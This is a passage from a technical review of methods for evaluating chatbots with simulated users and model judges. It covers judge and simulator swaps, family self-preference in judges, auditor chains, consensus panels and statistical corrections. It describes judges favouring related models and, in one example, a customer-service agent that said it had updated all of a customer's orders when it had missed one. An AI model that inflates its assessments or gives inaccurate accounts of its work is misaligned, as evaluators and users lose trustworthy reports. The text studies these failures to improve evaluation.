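The difference is therefore more accurate only if *C* is larger than *R*. With 65% in common and 35% left over, the typical error should fall by about 16%, since √(2 × 0.35) is 0.84. Zerhoudi's figures are close to this, with the average error falling 17%, from 19.9 percentage points for a single country to 16.6 for a difference.

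Using several simulators does not expose the errors they share. Disagreement among the six models identified unreliable estimates fairly well for differences between countries (AUROC 0.87) but less well for single countries (0.71), where the shared error remained. Human data worked better. Zerhoudi used it to measure the average error for each question in seven countries, then subtracted that error from the estimates for the other five, which reduced their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points.

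It is uncertain whether this carries over to chatbots. In a small exploratory analysis of dialogues about donating to charity, all the simulators overstated people's engagement, but they again estimated differences more accurately than absolute levels. Zerhoudi cautions that evaluators still have to test whether a simulator's error is similar enough across systems to cancel out.

The evaluation can rank two chatbots in the wrong order if they fail in different ways. Suppose the pipeline detects failures in 4% of chatbot A's conversations and 3% of chatbot B's, but cannot detect failures in another 1% of A's and 4% of B's. The evaluation ranks B as safer, even though B fails in 7% of conversations with real users and A fails in 5%.

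Using the same simulator for every target does not guarantee the same error either. ImpactBench keeps the model, instructions and settings fixed, but its simulator adapts each message to the target's previous reply, as a realistic user would. Dana may therefore become unusually trusting with a warm chatbot and more guarded with a terse one. The error can also grow with the target's faults. Zerhoudi cites earlier work on conversational search in which the simulator overstated the system's effectiveness at the turns where real users found little, an error that inflates the worse system's results more.

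If the simulator and one target chatbot belong to the same model family, their shared habits can also give that target an advantage over the others. Scoring the transcripts again with an unrelated judge would not remove this advantage because, as *Claw-Eval* (2026) points out, the simulated user's behaviour is already fixed in them. Small gaps between targets' scores need particular caution. Bodhwani and colleagues found that their overall ranking of 25 agents held up when they changed the simulator, but that their judge's rankings were unreliable among strong agents of nearly equal quality.

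Cancellation can also fail after a developer uses the evaluation to improve a target. Each round of changes removes failures that the simulator elicits and the judge detects, but leaves the hidden ones. Suppose chatbot A starts with detectable failures in 4% of conversations and hidden ones in another 4%, and its developer cuts the detectable rate to 1%. The reported rate falls by three-quarters, but the real rate falls only from 8% to 5%. A rival with detectable failures in 2% of conversations and hidden ones in another 2% would look twice as bad as A, although it fails less often with real users.

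## What happens when the judge or the simulator is replaced

The most direct way to find out how much a score depends on the judge or the simulator is to replace that model. A *judge swap* rescores the same stored transcripts with a judge from another model family. A *simulator swap* reruns the conversations with a model from another family as the user. The two swaps test for different things, so a good result from one doesn't imply a good result from the other.

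### What each replacement can show

The earlier formula for a judge's score needs more terms once the simulator can change too. For simulator *s*, judge *j* and target *t*,

*S*(*s*, *j*, *t*) = *q*(*t*) + *l*(*j*) + *f*(*j*, *t*) + *h*(*s*) + *a*(*s*, *t*) + *c*(*s*, *j*).

As before, *q* is quality, *l* is leniency and *f* is the judge's bias towards a related model. The new terms are *h*, how easy the simulated user makes the conversation for every target; *a*, the extra help a target gets from a simulator related to it; and *c*, the amount added to every score when a simulator and judge that are related to each other together leave failures undetected.

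If an evaluator compares the gap between two targets before and after a judge swap, everything cancels except the change in *f*, as in the earlier difference-in-differences. By the same reasoning, a simulator swap leaves only the change in *a*. The evaluator therefore can't detect the advantage a target gained from a related simulator by swapping only the judge, or detect a biased judge by swapping only the simulator. If the evaluator replaces both models at once, the scores give only the sum of the changes in *f* and *a*.

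The term *c* never affects the gap between targets, so the evaluator has to look at the scores of a single target that is unrelated to both families. If *c* is zero for unrelated pairs, then

*S*(A, A, *t*) − *S*(A, B, *t*) − *S*(B, A, *t*) + *S*(B, B, *t*) = *c*(A, A) + *c*(B, B).

Suppose the target passes 94% of its items when family A is both simulator and judge, 93% when family B is both, 90% when A simulates and B judges, and 91% when B simulates and A judges. Using related pairs has then raised the pass rates by a combined six percentage points (94 + 93 compared with 90 + 91). This calculation needs every combination of simulator and judge, and a *full crossing* also includes targets from each family. Even a full crossing doesn't show which scores are right, because the unrelated judge may be reporting failures that never happened, so people still have to read the disputed turns.

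Crossing three model families in each of the three roles (simulator, target and judge) gives 27 combinations but requires only nine sets of conversations, because a conversation depends only on the simulator and the target. Each judge scores all nine sets. With 200 conversations per set, that makes 1,800 conversations and 5,400 scorings.

Any swap also needs a comparison run with nothing changed, since scores vary by chance. Bodhwani and colleagues had the same GPT judge score a set of targets five times, and its rankings correlated with one another at only 0.74 on average. Someone who saw that much disagreement between two different judges could easily have blamed favouritism.

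### Four judges and the same 25 targets

Bodhwani and colleagues swapped the judge and the simulator in separate tests. Their targets were customer-service agents built on models from six developers, most of them run at two temperature settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played customers with retail and airline requests. After each conversation, a program checked whether the agent had left the company's database in the right state, so each target's success rate hardly depends on any model's opinion. Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) also read the transcripts, including the agent's actions in the company's software, and scored them from 1 to 7.

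All four judges ranked the targets roughly in order of success rate. The rank correlations were 0.94 for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, 0.92 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.84 for GPT-5.5. However, success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, so a judge could get a high correlation just by distinguishing strong models from weak ones.

The scores themselves depended on the judge's family. Opus 4.8 scored most targets higher than GPT-5.5 did, but by the same difference-in-differences calculation as before, its margin was 0.75 points larger for Claude targets than for the rest (an eighth of the range from 1 to 7). Sonnet 4.5 showed nearly the same excess (0.67) when compared with GPT-5.4. An evaluator who had checked Opus only against Sonnet would have found little sign of a problem, because both judges score Claude targets relatively high.

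Bodhwani and colleagues call this excess self-preference. The success rates suggest a more complicated explanation. The table gives the average rank of four groups of targets, where 1 is best:

| Targets | By task success | By Opus 4.8 | By GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (6 targets) | 5.5 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| GPT (3) | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (2) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 |

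Both judges put the three GPT targets first, although Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks. Opus 4.8, the Claude judge, ranked the Claude targets lower than their success warranted, and GPT-5.5 ranked them lower still, partly because it moved Qwen3-235B up by more than seven places. Subtracting 0.75 points from the Claude targets' scores would make Opus 4.8's judgments less accurate. Opus 4.6 at its default setting would drop from 5.03 to 4.28, close to a Qwen target with 4.23, even though Opus 4.6 succeeded on 84% of tasks and the Qwen target on 59%. The two judges differ in how they treat Claude targets, but much of the difference may come from GPT-5.5 underrating them. Task success is also an imperfect check, because the judges' instructions put compliance with company policy ahead of solving the customer's problem.

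The ranking was least reliable for targets with similar success rates, which is where a developer would most need it. Of the 300 pairs of targets, 87 had success rates that differed by less than ten percentage points but weren't tied. Opus 4.8 preferred the less successful target in 27 of those pairs, or 31%, compared with under 1% of the pairs that were further apart. Guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the 31% figure is wide, from 11.6% to 50.0%, because the 25 targets come from only 13 models. Some of the 27 pairs may not be in the wrong order. A strong target's success rate has a standard error of three or four points, so a small gap could easily reverse if the agents did the tasks again.

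Changing the judge did not solve this problem. The error rate on close pairs was 30% for GPT-5.4 and 39% for GPT-5.5, and averaging all four judges' scores again produced 27 errors.

### The same targets with a different customer

GPT-5.4 replaced the original simulator and played the customer in 2,850 new conversations. The judge's scores correlated with success at 0.93, compared with 0.94 before. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that the original ranking did not come from an affinity between the simulator and related targets.

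The correlation between success rate and the judge's score is a poor test of whether Claude agents benefit from a Claude customer. If a Claude agent understands a Claude customer unusually well, it will complete more tasks, which raises both measures, so they would still agree. A better test would compare each target's success rate with the two customers and check whether the Claude agents' success rates fell more than the others' when a GPT model played the customer.

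A smaller experiment used 12 configurations of one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, some deliberately weakened by limits on reply or conversation length. Their average success rate was 32% with the Claude customer and 21% with the GPT customer. Bodhwani and colleagues interpret this as GPT-5.4 being a more demanding customer, but the Claude agent may have done better with the Claude customer because the two models are related. Since every agent was a Claude model, the experiment can't separate *h* from *a*.

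The judge's approval was also a weaker sign of success after GPT-5.4 replaced Sonnet as the simulated customer. With Sonnet, 44% of the conversations the judge approved had failed, compared with 68% of all conversations, so the failure rate was about a third lower among approved conversations. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67% and 79%, a difference of about a sixth. An evaluator who has measured a judge's errors with one simulator should measure them again after switching to another.

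Changing the customer's personality had a larger effect than changing the model. Average success fell from 47% with the default customer to 27% when the simulator's instructions called for a mix of six temperaments, including impatient, distracted and sceptical. Replacing the simulator's model while keeping the same polite persona could miss most of this variation.

### Choosing what to measure judges against

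When two judges disagree, the evaluator needs an outside measure, usually human ratings, to show which is closer to the truth. In this study, a panel's satisfaction ratings closely matched two judges' ratings but were unrelated to whether the customer's task had succeeded. The panel also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return, and none of these correlated with success by more than 0.17 in either direction.

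In one conversation, a customer asked to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple. The agent said it had made the changes, and the customer left happy, but the agent had missed one of the orders. Nobody could have told this from the messages alone, and the judge gave the conversation 7 out of 7 while the panel gave it 5.5.

As instructed, the panel rated the feeling of being served, without seeing the agent's actions or the result. It also rated only 12 configurations of one agent, so the exact lack of correlation may not hold elsewhere. Model judges' ratings also depended on the evidence they saw. Across the 25 targets, 40.2% of conversations failed. When a model rated them as a customer would, from the messages alone, 32.7% of those it found satisfying had failed. When a judge could see the agent's actions and the goal, the figure was 20.0%.

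Dana's conversation has no database to check, so people's answers to the checklist questions are the better standard for comparison. The choice of simulated user alone could change a satisfaction rating. Among Bodhwani and colleagues' personas, the anxious and sceptical customers had the same success rate (38%), but their satisfaction differed by 1.2 points out of 7.

### One model as planner, user and judge

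*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots notice needs that a user has implied but not stated. In one dialogue, a user finishes planning an art installation and mentions loading the car. A good reply suggests packing the projector stand last so that it comes out first, while a poor one just wishes the user luck.

GPT-5.4 had nearly every role in this evaluation. It planned each dialogue, wrote the user's messages, set the criteria for each reply before seeing it, and then judged the reply, quoting it verbatim as evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the chatbot's side of 198 stored dialogues, and each target rewrote only the replies due to be scored. Because the conversations were fixed, the same replies could go to another judge. Harfi and colleagues did this for 50 dialogues and seven targets, using Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. The scores below are percentages,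 with half credit for a partial pass:

| Target | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Kimi K2.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Average of the four targets unrelated to any judge | 55.4 | 54.5 | 56.7 |

GPT-5.5 came first when a related GPT model was the judge, and Qwen3.5-397B came first under both outside judges. Each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so none of these results shows which of the two is better. Harfi and colleagues find the change somewhat reassuring because it shows that the broad order of the models does not depend on a GPT judge.

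The last row of the table shows that the three judges were about equally lenient towards targets unrelated to any of them. But each of the other three targets got its highest score from itself or a related model. After adjusting for leniency, the advantage was about eight points for GPT-5.5, six for Claude Opus 4.7 and five for Kimi K2.6. There are only three targets, and part of each advantage could be chance, but all three are in the same direction. The advantage appeared even though the judges had to quote evidence for every score.

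One of GPT-5.5's leads shrank but remained when other models replaced GPT-5.4 as judge. It was in "recovery", the behavior that most interested Harfi and colleagues, which means offering something useful after the user has finished the task. GPT-5.5 led the runner-up by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi. The runner-up scored between 27 and 29 under every judge, while GPT-5.5's score fell from 52.9 to 35.7 with Claude and 33.7 with Kimi. The lead therefore can't have shrunk just because the outside judges were stricter in general.

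Even the smaller lead is uncertain. Each target had about 50 such replies in the sample, so five points amount to two or three replies. GPT-5.4 also wrote the users' messages and the criteria that all three judges applied. If those messages and criteria favored the kind of help GPT models tend to offer, the outside judges would have rewarded it too. The study compared people's labels only with GPT-5.4's, so it can't establish which judge was right.

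Another experiment changed the conversations but kept the same judge. In 20 of the dialogues, GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini in writing the chatbot's side, while GPT-5.4 still wrote the user's messages. Scores rose for ten of the 11 targets compared, by as much as 13.5 points. The overall rankings before and after the change correlated at 0.80, but the recovery rankings correlated at only 0.59. The small Qwen3.5-9B fell from first to fourth for recovery. A target's rank can therefore depend on earlier turns it did not write, even when the simulated user and the judge stay the same.

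### How much a stable ranking can hide

Replacing the judge changed the results least in *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models as assistants that must read a user's images and act on them in simulated apps. GPT-5.4 played the user in 258 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each conversation on five criteria, such as whether the information was accurate, and the assistant had to meet all five. Ma and colleagues then rescored every conversation with Gemini 3.0 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. The judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.95 to 0.99, and Ma and colleagues found no evidence that the Claude judge favoured Claude models.

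This is good evidence that the broad ranking did not depend on the judge, but weaker evidence about the order of neighbouring models. If the 12 models were split into six neighbouring pairs and each pair swapped places, the correlation would still be 0.96. The top two models were Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded in 48.8% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded in 48.1%, a difference of two scenarios out of 258. A family preference far too small to affect the correlation could decide which of them comes first.

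The Claude judge's errors were conservative on average, so the reported success rates are too low. Three experts labelled 100 conversations and by majority vote passed 44. The judge passed 34, two of them wrongly, so it missed 12 of the 44 successes. The comparison doesn't show whether the judge missed Claude's successes as often as other models'.

Replacing the judge leaves other overlaps in place. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to check that each scenario could be solved, and any scenario it could not complete even when given the answers was sent back for correction or removal. They acknowledge that this may have helped Claude models. GPT-5.4 was both a target and the only simulated user. Instead of replacing the simulator, they had the judge assess whether the simulated user had behaved coherently, and excluding the conversations that failed this check did not change the ranking.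 The check guards against obviously broken conversations, but a simulated user that was coherent and unusually helpful to one model family would pass it.

### Replacing both at once

In *Claw-Eval*, Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user and judges the results in 38 professional consultations, where the target has to ask for information the user has not volunteered. To test for family preference, the team replaced Claude in both roles with Gemini 3.1 Pro, then with GPT-5.4, and ran all the conversations again for three targets. A target gets credit for a task only if it passes in each of three attempts. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks out of 38:

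| Target | Claude as user and judge | Gemini as user and judge | GPT as user and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 24 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 | 21 | 18 |

Claude came first in every column. When GPT replaced Claude as both judge and simulator, GPT-5.4 lost 5 tasks (13.1 percentage points), while the other two models lost 7 and 12 tasks, an average of 25.0 points. GPT-5.4 thus seems to have gained about 12 points relative to the other two. With Gemini in both roles, the Gemini model being tested lost 7.9 points and the others lost 5.2 each, so it seems to have done slightly worse relative to them with its own family.

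Both conclusions depend heavily on a few tasks. GPT-5.4's relative gain is four and a half tasks, and its standard error would be about five if the nine results were independent. The targets attempted the same tasks, so the true error should be somewhat smaller, but probably not small enough to make the gain convincing. Much of the gain comes from Gemini's drop to 13 tasks. If Gemini had lost seven tasks, as Claude did, GPT-5.4's relative gain would be only two.

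Whether Gemini seems to benefit from its own family depends on the baseline. Gemini scores nine tasks higher in its own column than in the GPT column, while the other two targets gain five and three, so it seems to benefit by about five tasks. Compared with the Claude column, it seems to lose one. Neither baseline is neutral, because each may already include an advantage for the family that serves as judge and simulator.

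*Claw-Eval* argues that a Claude bias would make Claude's lead largest when Claude plays the user and judge. Its lead over the runner-up is one task with Claude in those roles, two with Gemini and one with GPT. But when Gemini or GPT fills the roles, the runner-up is the target from the same family, so any favour towards it would shrink Claude's lead. Claude's lead over GPT-5.4 is three tasks with Claude in the roles, three with Gemini and one with GPT, which is compatible with a Claude bias. Its lead over Gemini is one, two and six tasks in the same order, which points the other way.

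All three targets also passed fewer tasks in the new settings, perhaps because the new users revealed less or the new judges were stricter. To pass a task, a target must score at least 0.75 in all three attempts. The same small increase in strictness can therefore make one target fail many more tasks, if its scores were just above 0.75, and leave another's results unchanged, if its scores were far above it.

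Even with many more tasks, the design could not show where GPT-5.4's gain came from. A GPT simulator may have given the GPT target hints that were easy for it to follow, or a GPT judge may have scored it generously. The team had good reason to run new conversations instead of only rescoring old ones, but all three judges could have scored each new one. The experiment already had 1,026 conversations (three simulators, three targets, 38 tasks and three attempts), so this full crossing would have required 2,052 more scorings and no new conversations.

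### Changing only the conversation partner

*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) carries out half of such a crossing for spoken dialogue by varying each model's partner. It tested three open models that can listen and speak at the same time: PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat. Each model talked to itself and to both of the others in 140 scenarios, totaling 7,560 one-minute conversations. The study scored both speakers, so every model served as target and as partner.

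This design lets an evaluator divide the variation in a score between the model, its partner and their pairing. The model explained 74% of the variation in whether it cut in during a pause, while the partner explained 65% of the variation in whether the model took its turn once the partner had finished. In a task where a model had to guard a secret, the same model gave it away in 39% to 63% of conversations, depending on which partner was asking. An evaluator who used only one partner would have taken one of those figures as a property of the model.

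The results also allow a test of whether models do better with a partner like themselves. Every model appears equally often in the self-pairings and the mixed pairings, so their averages are directly comparable:

| Task | Talking to itself | Talking to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an assigned role with an engaged partner | 59% | 61% |
| Keeping an assigned role with a partner who digresses | 51% | 60% |
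| Combining information to solve a problem | 18% | 20% |

None of the three tasks shows an advantage. This is evidence against the idea that a target always benefits from a related simulator, but short conversations between small speech models differ greatly from a counselling chat between two frontier models. The speakers also differed more in ability than in how closely they were related, and a weak model talking to itself has a weak partner.

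A program measured some behaviours, and Claude Opus 5 judged others from transcripts that identified the speakers only as A and B. None of the three speech models is a Claude, so the usual bias of a judge towards its own model family is unlikely to have affected the comparison. But if Opus misjudged something because the transcript left out part of what was audible, another Claude model could well make the same mistake, so agreement between them would not show that the verdict was right.

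The table brings the replacements together. None of these experiments varied simulator, judge and target in every combination.

| Study | Role replaced | Effect on scores | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodhwani and colleagues | Judge | The Claude judge's margin over the GPT judge was 0.75 points larger for Claude targets, on a 7-point scale | All four judges matched success well overall (0.84 to 0.94), but the main judge misordered 31% of close pairs |
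| Bodhwani and colleagues | Simulator | One Claude agent's average success fell from 32% to 21% | The judge's ranking still matched success (0.93) |
| Harfi and colleagues | Judge | Three targets scored about five to eight points higher with a related judge | First place changed under both outside judges; GPT-5.5 kept a smaller lead on recovery |
| Harfi and colleagues | Author of the chatbot's earlier turns | Ten of 11 targets scored higher | Moderately stable overall (0.80), less so for recovery (0.59) |
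| Ma and colleagues | Judge | No evidence that the Claude judge favoured Claude targets | Almost unchanged (0.95 to 0.99) |
| *Claw-Eval* | Simulator and judge together | All three targets passed fewer tasks, by two to 12 out of 38 | Claude stayed first; second place changed once |
| Kim and colleagues | Conversation partner | One model's rate of giving away a secret ranged from 39% to 63% | The order of the three models was the same with every partner on the three tasks above |

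## Correcting the scores: other judges, disguised text and human labels

People are the safest choice for settling disputed verdicts on serious items, but a large evaluation can produce more disputes than they have time to read, so the evaluator may pass some to a second model. How much this helps depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

Suppose a judge misses 25% of the violations committed by a target from its own family. A second judge, which also misses 25%, rereads every turn that the first one passed. If *m* is the miss rate of each judge and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of violations that both miss is

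*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation between the judges' misses | Violations that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% |
| 0.21 | 10.2% |
| 0.6 | 17.5% |
| 1 | 25.0% |

The second row uses the average correlation that Hossain and colleagues found among the errors of ten judges. At that correlation, the second judge catches about 59% of what the first one missed, but only 30% at a correlation of 0.6.

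The second judge also adds false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of clean turns and these errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag 9.75%. The second judge's new flags therefore need the same quote check as the first judge's.

An adjudicator related to the first judge will probably share more of its misreadings, and one related to the target may judge the target's failures too leniently, so it is best to choose one unrelated to both. When the targets come from many families, there may be no model that is unrelated to the first judge and to every target. The evaluator can then use different adjudicators for different targets, but must also have every adjudicator score a common set of turns to check whether some are more lenient than others.

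### Auditors from the same family and from others

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tested how well one model corrects another's judgement. They added a cue favouring one option to multiple-choice questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology. The cue was either a claim that most people had chosen the option (bandwagon), that experts recommended it (authority) or that the user believed it (sycophancy), or an irrelevant remark that mentioned it (distraction). After the first model answered, a second model, the auditor, read the same prompt and the first model's reasoning, then gave the final answer. The auditor was not told to look for bias.

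The table shows the share of correct final answers, with 200 questions behind each figure. The means follow from the other columns.

| | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 0.830 | 0.665 | 0.955 | 0.655 | 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, then Qwen2.5-72B | 0.835 | 0.740 | 0.927 | 0.725 | 0.807 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then GPT-4o | 0.887 | 0.828 | 0.940 | 0.640 | 0.824 |
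| Qwen2.5-72B, then GLM-5 | 0.575 | 0.715 | 0.930 | 0.890 | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.905 | 0.825 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then DeepSeek-V3 | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.790 | 0.690 | 0.620 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then Kimi-K2.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.805 | 0.715 | 0.605 |

Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on authority cues was 0.665 alone and 0.740 with an auditor from the same model family. A GPT-4o auditor did better than the same-family one on three of the four kinds of cue. Wang and colleagues conclude that auditing within a family is not enough.

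However, the comparison isn't direct. In the same-family pair, the larger Qwen model audited the smaller one's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how well a Qwen model corrects Qwen2.5-72B. The table also doesn't support a general rule that models from other families make better auditors. Only GPT-4o clearly raised the mean, and the same-family pair beat the other four auditors from outside the family, so picking an outside auditor at random would more likely have lowered accuracy than raised it.

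Kimi-K2.5 produced the strangest result. Alone, it answered 87.5% of the bandwagon questions correctly, and Qwen answered 83%. When Kimi audited Qwen, accuracy was 40%, so Kimi must have changed correct answers to wrong ones on roughly 43% of the questions. The drop may be partly due to a technical fault, such as misread answers. If it is real, a model's own resistance to a bias is a poor guide to how well it can review another model's reasoning. It would be safer to have the adjudicator record its own verdict on a turn before it sees the first judge's explanation.

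Wang and colleagues then chose the auditor by testing. They used half of the questions to measure how well each auditor corrected Qwen on each kind of cue, and the other half to test the resulting choices. They chose GPT-4o for three kinds and GLM-5 for sycophancy. Accuracy on the second half was 0.884, compared with 0.824 for GPT-4o throughout and 0.805 for no auditor. This method requires knowing in advance which cue a question contains. A checklist provides similar information, because the evaluator always knows which item is in dispute. One model may be the better adjudicator for "Does the target discourage the user from seeking help?" and another for a missing question about self-harm, and evaluators could use labelled examples of each item to choose between them.

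None of the four cues involves favouritism, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about correcting a judge that favours its relatives.

### Panels and consensus

A panel of judges replaces the single verdict with a vote or an average. If every judge misses the same 10% of violations, the panel will miss them too, however many judges it has. The five-family vote in Pombal and colleagues' study reduced GPT-5's excess on its own code but did not remove it.

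Bodhwani and colleagues measured how far such errors overlap by comparing five signals on 87 pairs of closely matched agents: the scores of three judges, a pooled score and a model's rating of customer satisfaction. At least one signal put the worse agent first in 60 of the pairs, and all five did so in four. If the errors were independent, at least one signal would be expected to err in about 76 pairs, and all five in fewer than one. The errors therefore overlap only partly, so averaging should be able to help somewhat. Yet averaging the judges' scores did not reduce the errors. They attribute this to the judges misordering the same pairs, but that explanation does not fit well with their own counts.

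Leaving out every pair whose gap in scores was within sampling noise did help. The error rate fell from 31% to 14.8% on the remaining pairs, but only 31% to 49% of the closely matched pairs were ranked.

Averaging worked much better in *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ten models answered 100 open-ended prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs. A single judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.65 on average, while the mean of all ten judges' ratings reached 0.89. One reason is that the judges rated their own answers from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' ratings, so some of these biases cancelled out.

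Ten judges cost ten times as much as one. UDA, which stands for "unsupervised debiasing alignment", tries to make each judge behave more like the average. It begins with Elo ratings, in which a model's rating *R* changes after every comparison:

*R* ← *R* + *K*(*r* − *p*).

Here *r* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *p* is the probability of winning implied by the current ratings, and *K* sets the size of the step. A small neural network chooses a new *K* for each comparison and replaces the 1 or 0 with a fraction. Its inputs describe the two answers and the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can learn to discount a win by an answer that resembles the judge's. The network is trained without human labels to move each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges' ratings.

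The method raised the average judge's correlation with people from 0.65 to 0.81 on prompts that were not in the training data, and reduced the spread between judges by 63%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs describing the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other slightly more, but their average correlation with people fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

The plain average (0.89) still beat UDA (0.81), so a team that already has verdicts from ten judges should average them. UDA makes sense for a team that wants to run only one judge from then on. UDA requires that judge to write its own answer to every prompt, and its training data came from 450,000 comparisons.

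Consensus also leaves shared errors alone, as Zhang and colleagues' simplified model shows. If judge *k* has error ε*ₖ* and the average error is ε̄, the correction changes the judge's error to

αε*ₖ* + (1 − α)ε̄, with α between 0 and 1.

The average of this over the judges is still ε̄. Any bias they all share remains in full, and an initially accurate judge moves towards that bias.

UDA leaves the text unchanged, so quotes could still be checked against it. But it corrects ratings built from many comparisons, so a reader who disputed a corrected rating could not trace it to a particular verdict and quote. UDA also works only on pairwise comparisons, so it would have to be adapted for yes/no items.

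### Asking the judge a different question

Another approach keeps the judge and changes its instructions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, first measured self-preference in 20 models. Each model compared its own answers with other models' answers of similar quality, meaning that the average of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. The measure is

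β = (rate of choosing its own answer) − (rate of choosing a designated answer when both come from other models),

and a choice counts only if the judge makes it in both orders of presentation. Eight models clearly favoured themselves. Nine did the opposite, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the harshest on itself at −0.229.

For four models with a high β, Yang and colleagues replaced the judge's overall verdict with five forced choices about which answer was better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won most of the five won the comparison. The idea is that a familiar style may sway an overall impression but has less influence on a specific question about accuracy.

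Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers. Much of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose β dropped by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. If the 31.5% is the mean of the four reductions, the other three models averaged about 19%. The size of the reduction is also hard to interpret because the paper describes the original format both as a direct choice between two answers and as separate ratings of each. Asking the judges to reason first did not reliably help.

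This method needs a longer prompt and a longer answer but no retraining, and quotes still match because the transcript is unchanged. However, it requires two replies to the same message, which simulated conversations rarely provide after the opening turns. A per-turn checklist already divides the judgement into narrow questions, and family preference persisted despite that division in Pombal and colleagues' experiments. I therefore expect a smaller benefit for a team that already uses a checklist.

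### Disguising the author

If a judge favours its own style, changing the style should weaken that preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with five judges on questions about long passages. Each judge compared its own answer and explanation with another model's. The researchers analysed pairs in which only one answer was correct, and the important cases were those where the judge's own answer was wrong.

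A model outside the group of judges replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own text less often, and they more often chose the rival's correct answer over their own wrong one. The swaps had much less effect when a judge that had written neither answer compared the same pair. In a study of 500 examples, people rated the original and altered versions as equal in quality. The improvement therefore probably came from disguising who wrote the answer rather than from making the answer worse.

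Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both explanations were in the judge's own style. The judges then favoured their own wrong answers more than before. Mahbub and Feng argue that, with the difference in style gone, each judge chose the answer it agreed with.

Rewording that preserves the meaning cannot remove this second cause. If a model treats "You can always talk to me" as a caring thing to say to Dana, it may write that sentence as the target and approve it as the judge, even after the sentence is reworded.

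Rewriting a turn also breaks the quote check. The judge quotes the altered text, but the stored transcript has the original, so even an accurate quote fails to match. This is easy to fix for synonym swaps. The program logs the position of each swap, checks the quote against the version the judge saw, and then restores the original words. If the quote includes a swapped word, the program should show the judge the original sentence and ask again, because the verdict may depend on that word. For example, replacing "always" with "also" in turn 8 would make the target's offer sound much less possessive.

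A full paraphrase has no such word-by-word record. The program could number the sentences and link each rewritten one to its source, but the judge would still be scoring words that the target never wrote. In a long conversation, the rewriting model would also have to disguise each of the target's turns, and each rewrite could add or remove a violation.

Disguising the text seems more useful as a test than as part of the official scoring. The evaluator can take a sample of conversations from targets inside and outside the judge's model family and score each one twice, once as written and once with words replaced by synonyms. If the disguise lowers only the related target's score, the judge has probably been rewarding a familiar style. The evaluator can then publish scores based on the original text, using a different judge for that target.

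### Steering the judge's activations

*Activation steering* changes the judge's internal processing and leaves the transcript alone. The evaluator collects cases in which the judge favoured its own text and cases in which it judged fairly, and subtracts the average activations of one group from those of the other. This gives a direction *v*. While the judge reads new transcripts, the software shifts its activations *h* along that direction:

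*h*′ = *h* − λ*v*,

where λ sets the strength. Because the text is unchanged, quotes can be checked as usual, and the method adds almost no running cost. But it requires access to the model's internals, which rules out judges available only through a commercial API.

The main risk is overcorrection. Jeong and colleagues' steered simulated pupil, for example, expressed doubt more often than real pupils do. A judge steered away from favoring its own model family could likewise start to fail good replies from models in that family. The evaluator would have to test the judge on both good and bad replies, and a gain measured on one model might not hold for another.

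### Correcting the totals

Evaluators often need an accurate violation rate more than a correct verdict on every turn. In that case, they can leave the verdicts unchanged and correct the rate using a *human anchor set*, a sample of transcripts that people have labelled.

Let π be the true violation rate, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge then reports violations at the rate

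*p* = π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp),

where the first part comes from real violations and the second from false alarms. Solving for π gives the *Rogan–Gladen formula*, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

π = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the earlier example of 1,200 target turns, this turns the judge's 8.75% back into the true 5%.

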